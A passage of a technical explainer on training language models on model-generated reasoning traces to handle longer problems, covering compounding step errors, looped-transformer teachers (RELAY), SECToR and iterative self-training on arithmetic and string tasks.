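# Training a language model on generated reasoning traces to extend its chain of thought to longer problems

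## What is training on generated reasoning, and why are longer problems hard?

Training on generated reasoning extends what a language model can do by training it on worked solutions written by a model rather than a person. One use is to teach a model to solve longer problems than its training data covered. For example, a model that adds numbers of up to ten digits almost perfectly may fail at fifteen. To address this, developers have an already trained model write out solutions to fifteen-digit problems, then train on those together with the original, shorter ones.

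Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time, and each token depends on the problem and on every token already written. The model draws token $z_i$ from $P(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}, x)$, where $x$ is the problem. It cannot erase tokens, so a wrong digit stays in the text and every later token depends on it. A model's chain of thought is the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic example: given 3×2+6÷3, the model writes 6+6÷3, then 6+2, then 8. A reasoning trace is one such chain with its answer, used as a training example.

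Writing out steps helps because it breaks one large choice into several small ones. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as picking one of $N$ possible answers, and derive an error that grows as $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions the inputs vary in. If a chain reaches the same answer through steps with $m_1, m_2, \dots$ options each, its error is at most proportional to the sum of the $m_k^{2/d}$. With a thousand answers and $d = 3$, choosing directly gives 100 units of error, while three choices among ten give at most about 14. Each extra step also adds a term to the sum, so past a certain depth more steps stop helping.

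Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen dataset. The model that writes the traces is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. When the teacher is the student itself or its previous version, it is usually called self-training.

### The four steps

The clearest statement of the procedure comes from Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Stripped down, it goes like this:

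1. Train a model on problems up to some length for which correct solutions are available. That length is the training limit.
2. Give a trained model longer problems, without solutions, and have it write the solutions.
3. Discard the traces that look wrong, by whatever rule is at hand (a filter), and mix the rest with the original data.
4. Fine-tune the student on the mixture.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round, and many experiments run dozens of them. In round $r$, Lee and colleagues build a dataset of pairs $(x, M_{r-1}(x))$. Where an ordinary dataset would hold the true solution to $x$, this one holds whatever the previous round's model wrote. The next model trains on the original data plus all the generated sets so far, with half of the sampled examples coming from the newest set. For addition with the digits written in reverse order, they started from two million correct examples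 of up to 16 digits, then added 50,000 generated examples per round, each round one digit longer. (In most of their tasks the model writes a bare answer. Multiplication is the one with a chain of thought.)

Yu and colleagues instead generate traces across the whole extended range in one round, merge them with the original data and fine-tune once. Keeping the original examples in the mixture, known as replay, is meant to preserve what the student could already do.

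This training works only if the teacher model can sometimes solve problems longer than those it was trained on. They need only be slightly longer, so a model trained on $n$-digit sums can serve as the first teacher if it gets a good share of $(n+1)$-digit sums right.

### What counts as the model's "own" reasoning

When people call traces a model's "own", they can mean that the same network writes the traces and then trains on them, as in STaR, a 2022 method that keeps the traces whose answers are right. They can also mean that the previous version of the model writes them, as in Lee and colleagues. The distinction hardly matters over a single round, but it matters a good deal over fifty, because the data set then holds text from fifty different models.

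In the loosest case, the teacher is a different network trained on the same data as the student. Yu and colleagues' method, RELAY, uses a looped transformer as the teacher and an ordinary autoregressive model as the student. The looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for harder problems.

All of these differ from distilling a stronger outside model. An outside teacher may have trained on correct solutions to long problems, in which case the student's new ability came in from elsewhere and there is no great mystery about it. With a teacher that had only the short solutions, any skill on long problems has to come out of what the short ones taught, plus whatever the filter adds. (The filter can add a lot. A rule that checks answers against a key is outside information too, even if the traces are home-made.)

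### Why accuracy falls with length

Length generalization is the ability to solve problems longer than those seen in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence that transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can do this as mixed. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model trained on strings of four elements was given a string of five and still answered with four. Yu and colleagues trained small autoregressive models on arithmetic with up to 15 operators, on edit distance (the fewest edits that turn one string into another) for strings up to length 30, and on finding the longest increasing subsequence of up to 100 numbers. Accuracy was perfect within those limits but dropped quickly beyond them.

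Longer problems are hard partly because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a problem takes $T$ steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then the whole trace is right with probability $p^T$.

| Accuracy per step | 15 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 46% | 28% | 0.6% |
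| 0.99 | 86% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the same law in terms of the per-step error rate $\varepsilon$, as $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ for $N$ steps, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the length at which success falls to a chosen level $s$ as $\ln s / \ln p$, where $p = 1-\varepsilon$ is the per-step accuracy. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 has a 50% chance of success at about 69 steps, and one with 0.999 has the same chance at about 693. This improvement multiplies the reachable length by ten, though it would barely change the success rate on short problems.

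*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on three kinds of task with 5 to 50 steps, using five models that are now old. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in two of the tasks. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tracked the values of seven variables with a fitted accuracy of 0.987 per step, which predicts 52% at 50 steps; it scored 55%. In the remaining task, where each new alliance or rivalry between agents changes what can be inferred about many others, every model's accuracy collapsed after about five steps. The formula also predicts how often a trace is flawless, but a model can reach the right answer despite a mistake. In the benchmark, 14.5% of correct answers followed a trace with a wrong step.

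Chapra and colleagues call $p^N$ an "optimistic envelope" because steps are not independent and one error corrupts everything after it. The conclusion is right, but the reason needs some care. Whether or not steps are independent, the chance of a flawless trace is the product of the accuracy at each step, given that every earlier step was correct. Errors do lead to more errors, but only in traces that are already flawed, so this doesn't make flawless traces rarer. The estimate $p^N$ is too optimistic only if accuracy falls as the trace gets longer, even when every earlier step is correct.

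In many models, accuracy on each step falls as the task gets longer, even when all the earlier steps are correct. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. When the experimenters rewrote the history so that every earlier total was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. When they planted errors in the history instead, accuracy fell further. Very large models lost almost no accuracy with a correct history, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Planted errors did not have this effect on models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In a test of how many additions a model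 could do in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean roughly one error in ten thousand steps under the constant-rate formula.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, model the decline for puzzles that require tracking an exact state. They give the error rate at step $d$ as $\varepsilon_0 + \gamma d / L_{\text{eff}}$, a baseline plus a term that grows with depth. For GPT-4o they use a slope of about a tenth of a percentage point per step. With a 1% baseline, adding that slope lowers the table's 86% at 15 steps to 76%, and its 78% at 25 steps to 56%. They fitted the slope to overall accuracy and did not measure it on correct histories, so it is mainly a guide to the shape of the curve. They also fine-tuned on traces of optimal length and gained only 0.9 percentage points, which they interpret as a limit set by the architecture. If they are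 right, and if the limit holds beyond their puzzles, longer traces won't help much on tasks of this kind.

The drop can be steep just past the training limit. Yu and colleagues took the model they had trained on sequences of up to 100 numbers and had it write traces for sequences of 105, which take eleven steps where the training data had at most ten. Accuracy on the individual numbers was 1.00 in the first step and about 0.8 by the eighth. In the tenth it lay between 0.27 and 0.50, and in the eleventh between 0.09 and 0.45. The separator at the end of each step stayed at 0.98 or better throughout. So the model kept the layout of a solution long after it had lost the content. (These figures include traces that had already gone wrong, so they mix the spread of old errors with fresh ones.)

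### Unfamiliar positions and thinner attention

One reason a step can get harder merely because it comes later is the way the model encodes position. A transformer needs an encoding to represent the order of its tokens, and some encodings don't work well past the longest length used in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) isolated this problem with a simple task, copying the token a fixed distance before the end. Training used lengths 8 to 16. With a learned vector for each absolute position, accuracy on longer inputs fell to about 0.07, where chance is 0.05, because training never adjusts the vectors for positions past 16. With rotary encoding, which depends only on the distance between two tokens, the model could still apply the rule to longer inputs, although accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.83 at length 48.

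That remaining error has a different cause. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. The attention weights must add up to one, so each additional token takes a little weight from the one that matters. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that with the standard softmax weighting and a finite vocabulary, this dilution is unavoidable once the input is long enough.

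Long input also hurts performance in a way that neither cause obviously explains. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded short problems with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell similarly when they masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The models are old, and some closed ones lost no accuracy on the easiest task. Still, a chain of thought resembles this padding in that each step lengthens the input to the next.

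Because of this, reasoning traces can hurt performance. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned models on logic problems with proofs up to the median length and tested them on longer ones. When the problems were varied and the proofs fairly short, models that wrote out a proof first did better than models that answered directly. On the problems with the deepest proofs, the proof-writing models did worse by as much as 50 percentage points, and their failure to stop writing contributed substantially to this.

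Length alone does not necessarily make models fail, though. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on simple chains of "if A then B". Most stayed at or near perfect accuracy through 64 steps. At 128 steps, accuracy fell only for some of the reasoning models, to 70% for the weakest small one, which still corresponds to about 99.7% accuracy per step. But nobody knows how long the chains in those models' training data were, so the result provides little evidence about how models handle chains longer than those they trained on.

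Evidence from real work also points the other way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, which measures AI abilities, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model should succeed half the time. Ord had suggested that agents fail at a constant rate on such tasks, but withdrew the suggestion in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that every model's failure rate falls as a task proceeds. A constant-rate formula is therefore too pessimistic about very long tasks. Agents that can run and repair their code can recover from errors, which may partly explain the decline. Pooling easy and hard tasks would also produce this pattern, because the tasks on which an agent lasts longest without failing are disproportionately the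 easy ones.

### Why not collect longer human solutions?

The obvious alternative is to pay people to write correct solutions to longer problems, but Sinha and colleagues consider human supervision of much longer tasks too expensive to scale. Doubling a problem's length may more than double the reasoning a person has to write out. The $p^T$ formula also applies to people. Someone who gets 99% of steps right will produce a flawless hundred-step solution only about 37% of the time, so somebody else has to check the work. For a sense of scale, most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR now needs much longer ones, according to its *february 2026 progress report*.

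Writing a program to generate solutions takes people less work per example, but as Yu and colleagues point out, it requires someone who can construct the problems, solve them and write the software. When a model generates the solutions instead, people mainly have to supply the longer problems. For addition or string copying, a few lines of code could print correct solutions of any length. Researchers withhold those solutions from training to imitate subjects where no such program exists, and use them only to score the trained model.

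## How does a separate teacher produce longer reasoning for a standard model?

In RELAY, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, a looped transformer generates the reasoning traces that a standard autoregressive model trains on. A looped transformer stays fairly accurate on problems longer than those it was trained on, but it ordinarily gives only an answer, so RELAY first trains it to write out the steps.

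### How a looped transformer computes

A standard transformer is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters, and the input passes through the stack once. A looped transformer has a short stack, or block, and feeds the block's output back into it as many times as the problem requires. The model first turns the problem $x$ into a list of vectors $e_0$, one for each token. It then computes

$$e_t = f(e_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

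where $f$ is the block, and predicts the answer from $e_T$. The parameters of $f$ are the same in every iteration, so the model can get deeper without getting bigger. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of these models, give the depth as $RL$ for a block of $L$ layers run $R$ times. The block in RELAY has three layers, so after 25 iterations the input has passed through 75 layers, with the parameters of three. The student also has three layers, and it gets its extra computation by writing more tokens.

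Each iteration of the looped model updates the vectors at all positions at once, and every position can attend to every other, whereas a token in the student can attend only to earlier ones. The looped model also handles far fewer tokens, because it processes only the problem and not the trace. An arithmetic trace rewrites the remaining expression after each operation, so its length grows with the square of the number of operators. Ignoring brackets, and counting each number and sign as one token, a problem with $k$ operators takes $2k+2$ tokens and its trace about $k^2+k$. Going from 15 operators to 25 lengthens the problem from 32 tokens to 52, but the trace from about 240 to about 650.

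Yu and colleagues think the standard model does worse because the long trace makes it hard for the positional encoding to reflect which tokens should attend to which. That may be right for arithmetic, but it fits less well for the longest increasing subsequence, where the standard model fails even though the trace is only about a tenth longer than the problem.

The direct forerunner of RELAY is *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024). They trained looped models on problems, answers and the number of iterations to run, with no intermediate steps. For example, copying a string of $n$ symbols took $n$ iterations, and adding two $n$-digit binary numbers took $n+1$. Because the same block must produce the answer after $T$ iterations on one problem and after $T-1$ on a slightly shorter one, training favours an operation that works equally well in any iteration.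 To solve a longer problem, the model runs the block more times.

Yu and colleagues first repeated this kind of training on arithmetic, edit distance and the longest increasing subsequence, with a million training problems for each. The looped and standard models had the same number of layers, the same width and the same rotary position encoding. Both were perfect within the training limit, but the looped model's accuracy fell much less beyond it.

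One reason to train a student instead of using the looped model directly is that someone has to choose the looped model's number of iterations. That is easy for a sum with twelve operators, but nobody knows the right number for translating a paragraph or summarizing an article. The looped model also doesn't show its intermediate steps. One could still use it as a verifier and keep the standard model's trace whenever the two models agree on the answer, but this fails when the standard model reaches the right answer through wrong steps.

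### One iteration for each step

RELAY relies on a similarity between the two models. A sum with three operators takes three written steps in a chain of thought, and the looped model gets three iterations to solve it. If each iteration did the work of one written step, one could read the steps from the looped model's vectors as it ran.

A looped model trained only on answers sometimes works this way by itself. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied models that had to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. In most training runs, the models followed about one link per iteration when they had enough iterations, and several per iteration when they didn't. But *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) found that looped models can exploit shortcuts in a task and reach the right answer without representing every intermediate result.

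Stage I of RELAY therefore trains the model to produce the steps. This requires short problems with correct worked solutions, which Fan and colleagues did not need. RELAY splits each solution into rounds and uses round $t$ as the target for iteration $t$. In the earlier example, 3×2+6÷3, the equals signs separate the rounds.

The rounds have different lengths, while the looped model has the same number of positions in every iteration. To make them fit, Yu and colleagues push each round to the right-hand end and fill the space on the left with padding tokens. For the example, the targets look like this:

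| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 3 | × | 2 | + | 6 | ÷ | 3 | = |
| Iteration 1 | · | pad | 6 | + | 6 | ÷ | 3 | = |
| Iteration 2 | · | · | · | pad | 6 | + | 2 | = |
| Iteration 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · | pad | 8 |

In the first iteration, the model has to replace 3×2 with 6. The rest of the expression, 6÷3=, stays in place because the text is aligned to the right. In the second iteration, 6÷3 becomes 2, and "6+" moves two places to the right. In the third, 6+2 becomes 8.

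The dots are padding, and a mask $M_t$ excludes all but the last of them from the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The mask is 1 at the positions that hold the step itself and at the last padding token, and 0 everywhere else. The last padding token has to count because it marks where the step begins, and whatever the model outputs to the left of it can be ignored. If a round is longer than the problem, it has to be split into shorter ones.

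A separate output layer predicts these targets from $e_t$. Writing $\tilde z_t$ for the padded round, the loss for the steps is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iter}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P(\tilde z_t \mid e_t),\, \tilde z_t\big) \odot M_t ,$$

where cross-entropy is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability, and $\odot$ applies the mask position by position. Another output layer predicts the final answer $y$ from $e_T$, with its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$. The total is

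$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{iter}} .$$

Yu and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and found that this worked without tuning. They compare it to ordinary training on chains of thought, which gives every token the same weight, including the answer. The comparison is loose, because the factor $1/T$ gives each token in the steps at most $1/T$ of the answer token's weight. In a problem with 15 operators, the answer token has at least 15 times the weight of any token in the steps.

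The looped model starts its next iteration from the vectors $e_t$ and doesn't use the tokens it has just output, whereas the student takes every token it writes as input. If the looped model outputs a wrong digit in step 4 but its vectors are correct, step 5 can still be right. But step 5 may not follow from step 4 as written. Errors in the vectors do carry over, and Liang and colleagues found that looped models rarely correct them.

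*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives each step its own group of positions and compares all of them with their targets at once, after the last iteration, so the number of iterations doesn't have to equal the number of steps.

### Three tasks in one model

A single looped model learned all three tasks, with a token at the start of each problem to indicate the task. The tasks are adapted from *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), and each has a standard solution method that breaks into regular steps.

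Arithmetic is the one above, with brackets added. Each step carries out one operation, so the number of iterations is the number of operators.

For edit distance, each step fills in one row of a table that compares the beginnings of the two strings, and the number of steps is the length of the shorter string. In this version, different kinds of edits add different amounts to the distance, so the correct answer for turning "otml" into "ottml" is 2, even though it takes only one insertion.

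For the longest increasing subsequence problem, the model writes, for each number in the input, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there. If the input begins 103, 110, 145, 217, 233, 18, 30, the trace begins 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. The answer is the largest entry in the trace. Each step covers ten entries and a separator. If the last group is short, the model repeats its last entry until there are ten. A sequence of $n$ numbers therefore takes $n/10$ steps, rounded up.

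### Fine-tuning the standard model

In Stage II, the looped model solves problems past the training limit. Joined end to end, its steps form a trace like those the standard model already trains on. These traces and original short examples make up a mixture of 100,000 examples per task, a tenth the size of the original training set.

| Task | Training limit | Longest generated trace | Iterations at each | Original examples in the mixture |
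|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (operators) | 15 | 25 | 15 and 25 | 42.5% |
| Edit distance (shorter string) | 30 | 40 | 30 and 40 | 60.8% |
| Longest increasing subsequence (numbers) | 100 | 120 | 10 and 12 | 73.2% |

The generated part covers every length in between. In arithmetic, the number of problems rises from 6,477 with 16 operators to 7,287 with 18, then falls to 4,048 with 25. For the longest increasing subsequence, it has between 1,198 and 1,479 problems for each of twenty lengths.

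It is hard to tell from the results whether this replay preserved what the student could already do, because the tests of the fine-tuned student include only one length per task within the old limit.

The procedure in the previous section had a filter at this point. Yu and colleagues describe no filter for the looped model's traces, so the teacher's mistakes went into the student's training data.

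### How accurate the teacher and student were

Training the looped model on steps also improved its answers. On problems past the training limit, the looped model trained on steps beat the one trained on answers alone, and both did far better than the standard model.

After fine-tuning, the standard model did almost as well as its teacher, and at some lengths slightly better. In both models, more than 90% of the tokens in the steps were correct at every length up to 25 operators, strings of 40 and sequences of 120. (That is a lenient measure. A trace of 650 tokens could be 90% correct and have 65 mistakes in it. Accuracy on the final answer is the more demanding test, and the fine-tuned model was well ahead of the original on that too.)

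The student trained on the teacher's traces for problems with up to 25 operators, and the tests also stopped at 25. So the experiment shows that a looped model's ability to handle longer problems can be passed on to a standard model, but it doesn't show whether the student can then solve problems longer than those it trained on.

Yu and colleagues also checked the looped model's traces token by token on sequences of 105 numbers, and the standard model's decline on the same task, described earlier, looks worse in comparison. The table gives the share of entries that are correct, excluding separators. Where this share differs among the ten positions in a step, the table gives the lowest and highest values.

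| Step | Looped model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.91–0.94 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.79–0.82 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.53–0.79 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| 11 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.09–0.45 |

The looped model made almost no errors until the last step. Even there, at least 98% of traces were right at any position. At least 2% of traces therefore had a mistake somewhere, and with no filter, the student learned from those too.

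On sequences of 101 numbers, by contrast, the standard model got at least 98% of entries right at every position in the first ten steps, but in the eleventh it got only 4% of the first entries right and none of the others, and it never put the separator in place. The model probably stopped after ten steps because it had never seen a trace with more. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the failure to errors that accumulate over the later steps, but accuracy had hardly fallen by step ten.

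The looped model can't make that mistake because the experimenters set its number of iterations, here eleven, from the length of the sequence. Part of its advantage therefore comes from information that the standard model never had. The fine-tuned student doesn't have this information either, so it has to determine when to stop. It can learn this from the traces, which always have the right number of steps.

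### The comparison with the student's own traces

Yu and colleagues tested whether the standard model could improve just as much by training on its own traces, without a looped teacher. They had the model write traces for slightly longer problems, then fine-tuned it on the traces that passed a filter. They did this in five phases, each with problems one unit longer than the last, because the model's accuracy falls too quickly for it to attempt much longer problems at once. In one version of this control, a trace passed the filter if its answer matched the true answer, and in the other, if it matched a looped model's answer.

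Both versions improved only slightly on the original model. According to the paper, this is because many of the traces that passed had the right answer but wrong steps. This is plausible for the longest increasing subsequence, where the answer is the largest entry and a mistake in a smaller entry often leaves the answer unchanged.

The size of the gap is another matter. According to the main text of the paper, the two arms of the comparison had "identical fine-tuning parameters and matched sample ratios across different lengths." The appendix says otherwise:

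| | Looped model's traces | Own traces |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Training | 500 epochs on all lengths | 100 epochs in each of five phases |
| Weights of arithmetic, edit distance and subsequence | 1, 10, 5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Longest arithmetic problem | 25 | 20 |
| Longest edit-distance problem | 40 | 35 |
| Longest subsequence problem | 120 | 105 |
| Generated 16-operator problems | 6,477 | up to 15,000 |

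(An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters.)

The most serious difference between the student with the looped teacher and the control is the length of their training traces. On problems with 21 to 25 operators, the student with the looped teacher had trained on traces of the same length as the test problems, and the control had not. The same applies to fifteen of the twenty new lengths for the longest increasing subsequence. The comparison is therefore fair only at the shorter end of each test range.

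The control trained less on traces with 20 operators than the other arm did. Both arms trained for 500 epochs in total, but these traces entered the control's data only in the fifth phase, so it trained on them for at most 100 epochs, at half the learning rate.

Differences in task weights may explain some of the gap on edit distance, which had 10/16 of the total weight with the looped teacher and 1/3 in the control. Arithmetic had 1/16 of the total weight with the looped teacher and 1/3 in the control, but the control still gained little on that task.

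Some of this was unavoidable, because a model that can barely solve problems with 17 operators can't write useful traces for problems with 25. The control therefore had to start small, and its short reach is partly due to self-training itself. But the paper doesn't include a reason for stopping the control at five phases. Lee and colleagues ran dozens of rounds of self-training in small steps and reached much longer problems.

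These objections don't affect the token-by-token accuracies, because those were measured on the traces before any model was trained on them. The looped model's traces were far more accurate than the standard model's. It is still unknown how much worse a student does when trained on its own traces, given the same schedule and lengths. Fine-tuning two copies of the standard model, with only the source of the traces changed, would test this. A third copy, trained on correct traces from a program, would show how much the teacher's mistakes reduce the student's performance. Such traces must exist for these tasks, since the experimenters needed the correct steps to score the models.

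### Setting the number of iterations

The experiments are small. By the usual count, three layers of width 256 come to a little over two million parameters, while current language models have billions. All three tasks follow a fixed procedure, and every answer is a single token. The extension is also modest, with two thirds more operators in arithmetic, a third more length in edit distance and a fifth more in the subsequence task. For the looped model, the subsequence task got only two iterations longer.

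The harder limitation to remove is that the number of iterations is set from the known length of the problem, and using too few or too many can spoil the result. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a simplified looped model to work out which points in a network are connected. They trained it with three iterations on chains of four points. With six iterations it was perfect on chains of sixteen, but with fewer it missed connections, and with more it reported connections that didn't exist. They proved that this kind of model has a limited range of useful iteration counts. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested models that had to combine several facts to answer a question, and also found that extra iterations helped up to a point and then made predictions worse.

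Tying the iteration count to the problem length during training can make results less consistent between runs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, using one iteration per digit, and tested them on up to 60 digits. All the models did well on numbers within the training range, but some also worked on much longer numbers while others failed soon after 20 digits. The standard deviation between runs was 12 percentage points, even when each model was scored at its best iteration count. Randomly varying the count during training, by up to five either way, made the runs much more alike. Letting the model learn when to stop often helped further, although some models settled into a stable computation that was wrong.

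These models learned from answers alone. RELAY's step-by-step targets may well make training more reliable, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs, so we can't check. An unlucky run would matter more here than usual because a poor teacher would fill the student's training data with bad traces.

Looped language models with billions of parameters now exist, and some don't need the number of iterations set in advance. Le and colleagues describe one, Huginn, that has been tested with a rule that stops it when another iteration barely changes its output. A rule like that could signal when a teacher has an answer, but it wouldn't divide the work into one written step per iteration, which RELAY needs to get a trace from the model. Most ordinary reasoning also has no agreed place where one step ends and the next begins.

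## Can a standard model act as its own teacher?

On some simple tasks, a standard autoregressive model can improve by training on its own solutions to longer problems, without a looped model. Small models given correct answers only for sums of up to 16 digits have reached 100 digits this way. Yu and colleagues gained very little from the same idea in their control experiment, so the choice of task and set-up must matter a good deal.

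### Search, reasoning and SECToR

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) describes an early loop of this kind that lasted more than a few rounds. Its method, SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning), follows the logic of AlphaZero, a 2017 program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network suggests a move, then a search looks ahead and usually finds a better one. Training teaches the network to pick the better move straight away. The next search starts from the improved network, so it finds even better moves.

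In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, and a policy improvement operator is a procedure that turns a policy into a better one. AlphaZero uses search as its operator. Zhang and Parkes treat a language model's next-token probabilities as the policy and propose chain of thought as the operator. A model can often solve problems step by step that it would get wrong if it answered directly. Its step-by-step answers can therefore train it to answer directly, and the improved model may solve harder problems when it reasons in steps again.

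The analogy between chain of thought and AlphaZero's search is weaker than it sounds. Zhang and Parkes cite a proof that AlphaZero's kind of search improves on a policy, however bad the policy is. No similar guarantee holds for chain of thought, and in Tong and colleagues' logic problems, models that wrote out a proof before answering did worse on the deepest problems. AlphaZero can also use the rules of the game to determine who won, whereas SECToR has no definitive way to tell whether a sum is right once the correct examples run out.

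### Slow and fast addition

SECToR teaches a model to add in two ways, and a special token at the start of each problem indicates which to use. In fast addition, the model writes the answer directly. In slow addition, it does one step of the method children learn at school. Given 141+123, it adds the last digits, notes that the answer ends in 4, and reduces the problem to 14+12. All problems have the form $a+b$ or $a+b+1$, so a carry can go into the smaller problem as the extra 1.

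Slow addition extends to longer numbers far better than fast addition. After training on sums of up to six digits, a model with 582 million parameters could take the slow step on seven-digit sums almost perfectly, while its fast answers to them were still poor. The loop exploits this gap. Once the model can add up to $N$ digits both ways, a round goes as follows:

1. The model writes slow steps for sums of $N+1$ digits.
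2. To get a direct answer for such a sum, the model takes one slow step, which leaves a sum of $N$ digits, and answers that one fast. It also tries two, three, four and five slow steps before answering, and the most common of the five results becomes the label.
3. A consistency check discards some examples of both kinds. The next version trains on the rest, mixed with shorter sums, until it can add $N+1$ digits both ways.

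To move on to the next length, the model had to get at least 75% of fast sums and 100% of slow steps right on 128 test problems of each kind.

In SECToR, a slow example always covers a single step, whether the sum has 7 digits or 28, so no trace contains a whole chain of reasoning. Slow examples get longer only because there are more digits to copy. SECToR therefore avoids much of the difficulty in Yu and colleagues' method, where the student has to write every step of a long solution in one go.

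The 582-million-parameter model was ByT5, which reads text one byte at a time and could hardly add at all beforehand: it got 4% of one-digit sums right. A script supplied correct examples of up to six digits. From seven digits on, the model wrote all its own training data, and the loop ran for 22 rounds, through 28 digits. It failed at 29. Zhang and Parkes then tested the final model's fast addition on 100 sums of each length:

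| Digits | 1–29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98–100% | 88% | 79% | 52% | 26% | 2% | 0% |

The loop failed at a length where the model scores at least 98% on fast addition. Moving on also required a perfect score on slow steps, so slow addition may have been what failed. Zhang and Parkes attribute the end of training to accumulated errors but don't specify which kind.

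Other runs stopped at fewer digits. A 300-million-parameter version needed correct examples of up to eight digits before its slow addition was reliable enough, and then taught itself up to 24. (Lee and colleagues describe the result as going from 6 digits to 24, which mixes up the two runs.) A second run of the larger model began self-training after five digits and reached 21. With so few runs, it's impossible to say whether it ended seven digits short of the first run because it started self-training earlier or because of chance.

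*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also assembles long answers from shorter ones, using a model's predictions on simpler components to construct training labels for harder problems. The addition problems grow by two digits per round for eight rounds, up to 23 digits, and the grid navigation problems grow from one room to thirteen. Weaker starting models could limit progress on the grid task.

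### Training on the model's output as it stands

Lee and colleagues' loop, described earlier, relies only on the model's ability to get slightly longer problems right and, for some tasks, on a filter. It does not use slow and fast versions of a problem or a policy improvement operator.

Each problem has a difficulty, such as its number of digits. The first model, $M_0$, trains on $\mathcal{D}_0$, a set of problems up to difficulty $d_0$ with correct solutions. In round $r$, the limit rises to $d_r$, and the previous model writes the solutions:

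$$\mathcal{D}_r = \{(x_i, M_{r-1}(x_i))\}, \qquad d_{r-1} \le \text{Difficulty}(x_i) \le d_r .$$

Fine-tuning $M_{r-1}$ on $\mathcal{D}_0, \dots, \mathcal{D}_r$ together gives $M_r$. (The paper shifts the numbering by one in places.) In the basic schedule, each round adds one digit, character or hop.

Half of all training examples come from the newest set $\mathcal{D}_r$. For addition with the digits reversed, each round has 1,500 updates of 1,024 examples, so the model sees each of the 50,000 new sums about 15 times. The other half is sampled "uniformly at random" from all the older sets, which could mean evenly across examples or evenly across sets. By round 84, when the numbers reach 100 digits, the original correct sums make up about 16% of training in the first case but less than 1% in the second.

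Most of the experiments use a six-layer transformer with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch without positional encoding. The model can still infer the order of its tokens because each token can attend only to those before it. A solution counts as correct only if every token is right.

### How far each task went

| Task | What the model writes | Training limit | Length reached | Rounds | Filter |
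|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | Answer only | 16 digits | 100 digits | 84 | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | Answer only | 10 characters | Over 120 | About 100 | None |
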